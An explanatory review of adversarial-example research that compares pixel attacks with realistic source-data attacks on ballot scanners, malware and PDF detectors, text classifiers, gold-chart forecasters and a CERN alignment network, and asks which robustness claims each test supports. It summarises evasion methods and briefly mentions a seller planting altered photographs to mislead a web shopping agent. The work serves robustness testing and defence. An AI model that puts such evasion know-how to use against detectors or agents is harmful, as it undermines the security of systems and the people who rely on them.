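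Studies of voting machines offer a different paired comparison, between digital images and their printed and scanned versions. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes pixel attacks on 144,000 ballot images, which the researchers then printed and scanned. The type of attack that did the most harm to the digital images was not the one that did the most harm after printing. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), nearly every model resisted nearly every black-box attack better after printing and scanning. Some networks made no errors under query-based attacks, but every model misread at least some printed images that had been prepared on other models. Testing only the strongest digital attack on paper may therefore overestimate a model's robustness.

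### Training on the cheap attack

Whether cheap training protects a model is easier to test. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, train one copy of a model on the cheap attack and another on the realistic attack, then run the realistic attack on both. If the copy trained on the cheap attack resists about as well as the other, the cheap attack is a good proxy. The result can be written as the share of the possible gain that cheap training achieves:

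$$\text{share} = \frac{r_{\text{cheap}} - r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\text{real}} - r_{\text{none}}}$$

Here r is the model's robust accuracy against the realistic attack, and the subscript says which attack the training used.

Tong and colleagues tested detectors of malicious PDF files. Their realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file and runs each version in a sandbox to check whether it still does harm. A second attack, which takes less computation, changes the detector's input features directly.

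Dyrmishi and colleagues ran similar experiments in three other fields, each with a realistic attack and an unrealistic one that takes less compute. For text, the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces important words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes letters and produces words such as "pKorly". For traffic from botnets, which are networks of infected computers, the realistic attack, FENCE, keeps related figures consistent, while PGD ignores those rules. For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, rewrites the program file and checks it in a sandbox, and the unrealistic attack is again PGD.

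The last column of the table applies the formula to their published figures.

| Task | Realistic attack | No attack training | Cheap training | Realistic training | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% | 24% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% | 12% |
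| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% | 3% |
| PDF detector SL2013 | EvadeML | 16% | 62% | 96% | 58% |
| PDF detector Hidost | EvadeML | 2% | 70% | 98% | 71% |
| PDF detector PDFRate-R | EvadeML | 2% | 100% | 96% | 104% |

Training on unrealistic examples can thus provide either almost no protection or full protection against realistic attacks. When Dyrmishi and colleagues used four times as many unrealistic examples, robustness to realistic attacks did not improve on either text or malware.

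It also isn't enough for attack examples to obey the known rules of the data. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the malware detector on MoEvA2, a slower attack whose examples satisfied every rule the researchers had written down. The detector then scored 75.75%, slightly worse than with no attack training.

The botnet figure of 100% covers only malicious traffic, and a model that flags nearly all traffic would also reach it. The model still ranked malicious traffic above normal traffic about as well as before, but that measure doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging traffic. A count of false alarms would show whether the model flags too much normal traffic. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network. That may explain part of PGD's failure, though MoEvA2 needs no gradients and failed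 too.

### Direction, size and coverage

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the direction and size of the change each attack makes to an input. They measure direction with the cosine between the unrealistic change and the realistic one, which is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They measure size by dividing the distance the attack moves an input by the distance from that input to the nearest real example of the attack's target class.

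On malware, the average cosine was 0.39, an angle of about 67 degrees. PGD moved programs 0.02 times the distance to the nearest harmless program, while AIMED moved them 42 times that distance. On text and botnet traffic, the cosines were between 0.88 and 0.97, and the changes were much closer in size. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port.

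The malware result fits this explanation well, but direction and size don't explain why training on unrealistic examples worked so much better for botnets than for text. On film reviews, the two attacks made changes of almost the same size (0.90 and 0.84), yet training on unrealistic examples achieved only 31% of the gain. On the Neris traffic, FENCE moved inputs about four times as far as PGD (0.49 against 0.12), and training on unrealistic examples achieved all of the gain. Coverage may account for the difference. TextFooler's altered versions of positive film reviews were 72% more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so training on misspellings didn't cover many realistic changes.

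The malware average of 42 is also doubtful. The published table gives a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, whose average is only 0.02, and of 0 for AIMED. The table probably swaps the two standard deviations. If so, a few extreme programs could account for much of AIMED's average.

Tong and colleagues used knowledge about the source data to improve the feature-space attack. They prevented it from altering *conserved features*, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 of Hidost's 961 were conserved. Training on the restricted attack raised robustness from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. For a picture of technical indicators, the equivalent would be to train on changes that keep every block uniform.

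Training on one realistic attack can also leave a model vulnerable to others. The PDF detectors trained on EvadeML mostly scored 0% against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, while those trained on the restricted low-compute attack scored 100%. Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on only 40 training files to save time, which may have narrowed the protection it gave. On text, by contrast, training film-review models on TextFooler also protected them against PWWS, another synonym attack, raising robust accuracy from 12.2% to 27.5%.

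None of these training experiments used images. Tong and colleagues raise the question of whether training on small pixel changes protects vision models against physical attacks. The closest evidence from rendered images comes from El Maouaki and colleagues, whose input filter for byte plots roughly halved PGD's success rate but did not reduce the success rate of rebuilt malware files.

### Changing how the data are presented

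A developer might instead look for a form of the data that makes a model more robust. *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness* (Alemany and Pissinou, 2020) compared several forms for a recurrent network that recognises physical activities from 22 body-sensor readings. The transformed data were numbers, not images. Compared with using the raw data, summarising the readings as candlesticks reduced robustness by 60.98%, and smoothing them with a moving average reduced it by 7.32%.

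Principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the readings with a smaller set of combined values, improved robustness by 24.39% when it kept 11 values. Robustness fell by 43.90% with 18 values and by 60.98% with 6. Alemany and Pissinou estimate that the data vary in about 9 to 11 dimensions. They argue that extra values give the attacker directions that the data don't use, and that too few values lose information.

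Their figures also show how much such rankings depend on the budget. The attack needed a change of 0.76 to reach 30% success against the network with 18 values, compared with 0.51 for the raw data and 0.40 with 11 values. By that measure, the network with 18 values was the most robust of the three, but at a budget of 0.80 it was the least robust.

The comparison is also limited because the attack appears to change the network's inputs after the transformation. One candlestick summarises a window of 20 time steps, so changing a candlestick by 0.1 requires different interference with the sensors than changing a raw reading by 0.1. Comparing pixel scores for two kinds of price chart has the same problem. To learn which chart better protects against a trader who manipulates prices, a tester has to allow the same price changes for both.

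### When a pixel result is a useful proxy

Together, these experiments suggest when a pixel attack can replace a source-data attack:

- Its changes point mostly in directions that changes to the source data can produce.
- Its changes are about as large, measured in the image.
- It covers the range of changes available to the attacker, not just one kind.
- For ranking models, it succeeds against some much more often than against others.

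An uploaded picture meets the first three conditions because the pixel attack is the realistic attack in that case. The gold images mostly fail them. On the simplified hard-edged chart, any visible price change is far larger than Ma's budgets. On the indicator image, a pixel attack with random signs inside each block has a cosine of at most about 0.06 with any change that keeps the blocks uniform, far below the 0.39 at which low-compute training failed on malware. Real gradients may be less random, so a tester should measure the cosine on the actual model.

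On a new task, a tester can check the proxy on a small scale before relying on it:

1. Build a source-data attack and run it on about 100 inputs. For a price chart, it could search over the last few closing prices and volumes, redraw the chart each time and work out the correct label again.
2. Check the strength of this search as for a pixel attack, with more steps and a second method.
3. Measure the cosine and the relative size of the two attacks' image changes on the same inputs.
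4. To check prediction, train at least ten models that differ in design and training, and choose budgets at which neither attack always succeeds. Then compare the two rankings. With ten models, a rank correlation below about 0.65 could easily be chance.
5. To check protection, train one copy of the model normally, one on pixel attacks and one on source-data attacks, and calculate the share of the gain. Report accuracy without an attack and false alarms for all three.
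6. Test the trained copies against another source-data attack that played no part in training.

The training check can start with a small batch of pixel-attacked images. If these bring no gain, Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest that the developer would do better to spend the remaining time on the source-data attack.

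## Which robustness claim does each test support?

A test supports a claim about the changes it searched, the model it ran on and the outcome it measured. A broader claim needs a further premise. The table lists six tests, with an example result for each.

| Test and outcome | Strongest claim that follows | Nearest claim that does not follow | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise causes no errors | Noise of this kind and size rarely changes the answer | No change of this size alters the answer | Harmful changes are common enough for random draws to hit one |
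| A pixel attack succeeds | Someone who can write these pixel values can change the answer | Someone who controls the source data can change the answer | The renderer would draw the altered image from data that person can supply |
| A pixel certificate | No image in the ball changes the answer | No small change to the source data alters the answer | Every such change keeps the image inside the ball |
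| A source-data attack through the real renderer succeeds | An attacker with the stated access and knowledge can make the model err | Real attackers can profit from the model's errors | Attackers have that access and knowledge, the rest of the system acts on the error, and the gain exceeds the cost |
| A source-data certificate | No data change in the stated set alters the answer | No attacker can make the model err | The set covers everything attackers can do, and the answer is correct for every input in it |
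| An attack on the deployed system fails | This attack did no harm to this version of the system | The system is secure | No better attack exists, and the system stays as it is |

A random noise test can support a numerical upper bound on the error rate. If 1,000 independent draws cause no error, the error rate under that noise is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 0.3% error rate would pass all 1,000 draws only about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05).

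*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) distinguishes exact certification methods, which determine whether a harmful change exists within the limit, from conservative ones, which either confirm robustness or give no verdict. If a conservative method can't certify a model, that doesn't show that an attack exists.

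They also show that a certificate can cover the wrong set. In their experiments on time series, a small perturbation could move a series further than the distance between two series of different classes. A model certified for a ball of that size around one of those two series would assign both to the same class.

A source-data certificate can be easy to get when the attacker has few options. Suppose an intruder can alter only today's closing price in a gold data feed, by up to 2.50 yuan up or down in steps of 0.01 yuan. There are then 501 possible prices, including the true one. The operator can redraw both images for each price and run the model 501 times. If the forecast never changes, the test certifies it for that day, renderer and intruder. The certificate would not cover an intruder who can also alter the trading volume.

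An end-to-end test can give a very different result from a test of the model alone. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds that such attacks work less well against image classifiers that companies run as cloud services. If an attack on a deployed system fails, the tester may not know whether the model resisted it or a query limit stopped it. A robustness claim that depends on the query limit no longer holds if the operator removes the limit.

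### Five sentences about the gold models

The following sentences run from the narrowest claim to the broadest.

| Sentence | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "ResNet-18's predictions flip under tiny pixel changes." | Yes | On the indicator image, a quarter of a grey level reversed nearly every correct forecast |
| "An intruder who can write to ResNet-18's input array can reverse its forecasts." | Yes, for correct forecasts and an intruder with the weights | The attack had exactly this access, but never tried to reverse wrong forecasts |
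| "The network has learned texture instead of market signals." | Not yet | The perturbations mix texture inside the blocks with shifts of whole blocks |
| "Late fusion keeps Lite-CNN reliable when a trader distorts the indicators." | No | False prices change both images, but the test changed only one |
| "Traders can manipulate this model." | Not yet | No test has searched over prices and volumes |

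Lite-CNN lost far fewer correct forecasts than ResNet-18 at the same perturbation budget, so the supported claims are specific to ResNet-18. The claim that "the gold models flip under tiny pixel changes" would be too broad.

The sentence about traders may still be true. A poor pixel score doesn't establish it, and a good one wouldn't have refuted it.

### How to test the stronger claim

To find out whether someone who controls the source data can manipulate a model, a tester can proceed as follows:

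1. List what the attacker can alter, when, and what they know at that moment. A gold trader can affect today's close and volume but not last week's, and doesn't know tomorrow's price.
2. Set the budget in units the attacker pays in, such as money for a trader, added bytes for a malware author, or visible edits for someone who sends a marked text.
3. Search over the source data and draw every candidate with the real renderer. If the renderer provides no useful gradients, use a smoother copy to find candidates, then redraw them with the real one and count only those that still succeed.
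4. Work out the correct answer again for every altered input.
5. Run the successful candidates through the whole system and record the final decision: the order, the quarantine or the click. Do the same with random changes of equal cost.

Choosing the budget takes the most thought. Suppose a trader must buy 100 kg of gold to push the close from 500 to 502.5 yuan per gram, and the price rises evenly during the purchase. The trader pays an average of 501.25 yuan per gram. If 30% of the rise lasts and the market doesn't otherwise move, the gold is worth 500.75 yuan per gram the next day. The trader has lost 0.50 yuan per gram, or 50,000 yuan, before fees and any further fall in price as they sell. The attack makes sense only if the trader earns more than that from the wrong forecast.

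An attacker's effort also includes human work. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) discusses a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their own expertise. A budget that counts only queries would rank the slower attack as less demanding, although an attacker in a hurry might prefer the faster one.

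The success rate in step 3 should be calculated over all inputs that the model originally got right, including those for which the search could not build a working file or a valid price record. The checks on search strength described for PGD also apply here.

### A worked case: aligning a crystal at CERN

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) carries out most of these steps for a network at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The network takes two series of numbers instead of an image, and the fixed program that prepares them serves as the renderer.

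A crystal collimator is a bent crystal that steers stray particles away from the beam and into an absorber. It works only within a narrow range of angles, which operators find by rotating the crystal and watching two beam-loss monitors. Channeling occurs when the crystal lines up, and losses then typically fall at the crystal and peak at the absorber. The network classifies each window of the two signals as channeling, a weaker effect called a partial well, or no channeling. Operators then pick the region of best alignment from the curve of the network's outputs.

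Before the network receives a window X, the program subtracts each signal's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

$$N(X) = \frac{X - \mu(X)}{\sigma(X)}$$

It then adds zeros on the left until each signal has 630 values.

There is no malicious attacker in this case. Fink and colleagues wanted to know whether plausible noise could mislead the network. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, while fluctuations in the beam affect both at once. They therefore limited the change to signal c at time t to

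$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\,\big(0.10\,u_t + 0.02\,v_{t,c}\big), \qquad |u_t| \le 1,\; |v_{t,c}| \le 1$$

Both signals share u, and each has its own v. The limits of 0.10 and 0.02 come from noise in normal signals and are meant as cautious upper bounds.

A standard attack would skip these steps and change the normalised values within a ball. Fink and colleagues prove that every such ball, however small, contains inputs that no signal could have produced. For example, a signal with the values 1, 2 and 3 becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22 after normalisation. Raising the middle normalised value to 0.1 changes the mean to 0.03. But every normalised signal has a mean of exactly 0, so no readings from the monitor could give this input.

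They placed the noise formula, the normalisation and the padding in front of the network as an extra layer, so that the search covered only possible signals. PGD could then follow the gradient back through that layer to u and v. They also ran simplified attacks that left out parts of this setup. They then rebuilt each result as a signal and checked it on the deployed program. The network classified 93.9% of the 296 test windows correctly without an attack. The table shows the robust accuracy that the attack software (Foolbox or ART) reported and the robust accuracy after the check.

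| What the attack changes | Software | Reported | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signals, through the full program | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| The signals, through the full program | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| The signals, with μ and σ fixed at their old values | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| The signals and the padding | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| The normalised values, corrected for padding and normalisation | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
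| The normalised values, uncorrected | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

Anyone who ran only the attack in the last row would have reported that the network failed almost completely, but most of those failures disappeared on the deployed program. When PGD could change the padding, it also optimized values that are always zero in practice, so it found fewer real failures than the full attack.

The 66.9% is puzzling because this attack did more damage than the full one, even though the check should remove every change that the noise formula does not allow. Fink and colleagues describe the check as covering the padding and each signal's total limit. If it did not also cover the split between shared and separate noise, it would have accepted changes of 0.12 standard deviations in opposite directions, which the formula does not allow. If it did cover the split, the full attack failed to find some valid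 failures, and the true robust accuracy is at most 66.9%.

The correct label needs no recalculation here, because noise in a monitor doesn't turn the crystal.

A single misclassified window matters little to the final decision, since operators look at the whole curve. Fink and colleagues therefore searched for one perturbation that would mislead the network over a run of neighbouring windows. On one scan, they changed the network's output smoothly from channeling to partial well across the targeted windows. In operation, such an error could lead to an unnecessary new scan. However, the experiment examined only the curve, so it doesn't show whether an operator would have chosen the wrong angle.

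Fine-tuning the network on perturbed signals raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2%. With the noise limits doubled, robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 57.8%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of about one window.

These figures show that harmful noise exists within the limits, but they don't measure how often it occurs. Running the network on many random draws from the same formula would estimate the expected error rate. There is also no robustness certificate, because proof software needs special methods to handle the square root and division in the normalisation.

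### Keeping the renderer out of the attacker's hands

An operator who wants to rule out pixel attacks can accept only source data, render every image on their own machine, and reject any image that no source data could produce. The protection this gives depends on what the operator receives.

An operator who has the prices can check the chart by drawing it twice, on separate machines, and comparing the results. If the operator has only a picture, the picture has to pass a test specific to the renderer, such as those described earlier for indicator grids and Gramian angular fields. For the CERN network, each unpadded signal must have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the padding must be zero.

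Such tests need some tolerance, because saving and compressing an image changes its pixels slightly. A tolerance of one grey level would let through the perturbations that reversed ResNet-18's forecasts. The operator can avoid this by recovering the source data from the image, rendering that data again, and giving the model the new image. The model then receives only images the renderer can produce, and faint texture inside a block has no effect unless it changes the recovered data.

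This check prevents attacks that alter the pixels, as long as nobody tampers with the operator's own software. But it doesn't establish that the source data are true. A forger can draw a perfect chart of invented prices, and a trader can make false-looking prices real by trading at them. The CERN results show the same limit. The check would reject the impossible inputs behind the 9.5% result, but it would accept the noise that lowered accuracy to 79.4%, because that noise is in the signal itself.

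The defence is also much weaker for some renderers than for others. Nearly any array of grey levels in a byte plot corresponds to some file, so a test for impossible images rejects almost nothing, and the operator would have to check whether the file runs. On a web page, the browser correctly draws a seller's altered photograph, which is how WebMirage reached the agent. When customers upload scans, the operator has no renderer to control.

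For price charts, the defence takes little effort and is worth having. Once the model can receive only redrawn charts, a poor score inside the pixel ball is no longer evidence of a security problem in normal operation, and the operator should focus testing on false or manipulated prices.

### Do small pixel changes deserve so much research?

The gap between pixel tests and real attackers has divided researchers for years, and the dispute concerns photographs as much as rendered images.

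In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. Attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the attack to succeed. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

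They also question the invoice type of attack, in which software and a person read different amounts. In their example, a bank clerk who later compares the image of a cheque with the transaction would see the mismatch and discover the fraud. An ordinary forgery that deceives both the software and the clerk may therefore serve the criminal better.

Their strongest argument concerns an attacker who changes nothing and waits for the model to make a mistake. Hardened models often make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so they are easier targets for this attacker. The gold models are right about 54% of the time, so the attacker would get a wrong forecast on almost half the days.

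A model that is robust within a pixel ball may also still fail on larger changes that preserve the image's meaning. Gilmer and colleagues tested the handwritten-digit network that Mądry's group had hardened. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change. They also caused errors by drawing a random line across the digit, which took a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model.

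Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, whose results were uncertain for some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. NIST cites the review of these samples, which identified 100 adversarial pages. Most of the uncertain samples were unlike anything in the training data, and the evasive pages they examined used decades-old tricks. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past several layers of filters, and few messages reach the layer where deep learning matters most.

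The researchers examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so this evidence would miss any gradient attack that pushed the model to a confident wrong answer. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders don't have the model's weights and can't query it, and because network features constrain one another. It argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the more practical threat, and that most defences against gradient attacks require too many resources for what they achieve.

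### The case for the pixel ball

One reply is that gradients only speed up an attacker's search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. If so, a white-box test finds weaknesses that a patient attacker could find anyway. This reply depends on an assumption about how attackers would work, and it gives no reason to test small changes in particular, so it is a better answer to Apruzzese and colleagues than to Gilmer and colleagues.

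Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce FGSM, is one of Gilmer's co-authors but disagrees with part of the paper. In his view, what matters for security is how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. An ordinary mistake has to be waited for, while FGSM produces one almost every time on an undefended network. He proposes weighing accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attackers are likely to be present. If hardening costs a in ordinary accuracy and gains b in accuracy under attack, it pays when the share of attacked inputs is above

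$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

In the CIFAR-10 test by Mądry's group, training on PGD images lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and raised accuracy under PGD by 42.3. The PGD-trained network is more accurate overall if more than 7.9/(7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%, of inputs come from an attacker who uses PGD within the test's perturbation limit. That share is high for most services, but it may not be for a filter that criminals target constantly.

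Others defend the pixel ball as a well-defined research problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on large language models have become hard to define, because nobody can state exactly what counts as harmful output or which inputs an attacker may use. With pixel balls, researchers could at least compare methods and discover when a defence had failed. If the field can't solve that problem, they see little hope for the vaguer ones. They also call robustness in a small ball necessary but not sufficient for general robustness.

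Gilmer and colleagues answer the research argument by saying that the best solutions to the pixel-ball problem so far essentially optimise the toy score and don't seem to carry over to other problems. The inventors of FGSM did mean it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over. Rando and colleagues concede that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. They also acknowledge the view that researchers who have moved on to unlimited attacks are finally working on the real problem.

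For rendered images, the weakest part of the defence is the claim that robustness within the pixel ball is *necessary* for robustness against a real attacker. The claim holds when the attacker can produce every image in the ball, as with an uploaded picture, because the attacker can then exploit any failure there. It can be false when the operator draws the image. The model f′ constructed earlier, with a hidden pattern that cancels within every indicator block, fails badly inside the ball but gives the same forecast as f for every price history. So if f withstands every change that traders can make to prices, f′ does too.

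Gilmer's objection also holds up fairly well for newer attacks. When a seller plants an altered product photograph for a web agent, the picture must still look like a normal product photograph to shoppers, but the seller can start from any photograph and change it visibly. A test that allows changes of only a few grey levels to one fixed picture leaves out most of what this seller can do.

To reduce the confusion, Rando and colleagues want each paper to state why it studies attacks and to be judged accordingly. They recognise at least two valid reasons, to find real security weaknesses and to understand how models work. Ma describes the gold test as a stress test, which puts it under the second. A paper on market manipulation would have to report what the false prices cost and which trades they caused.
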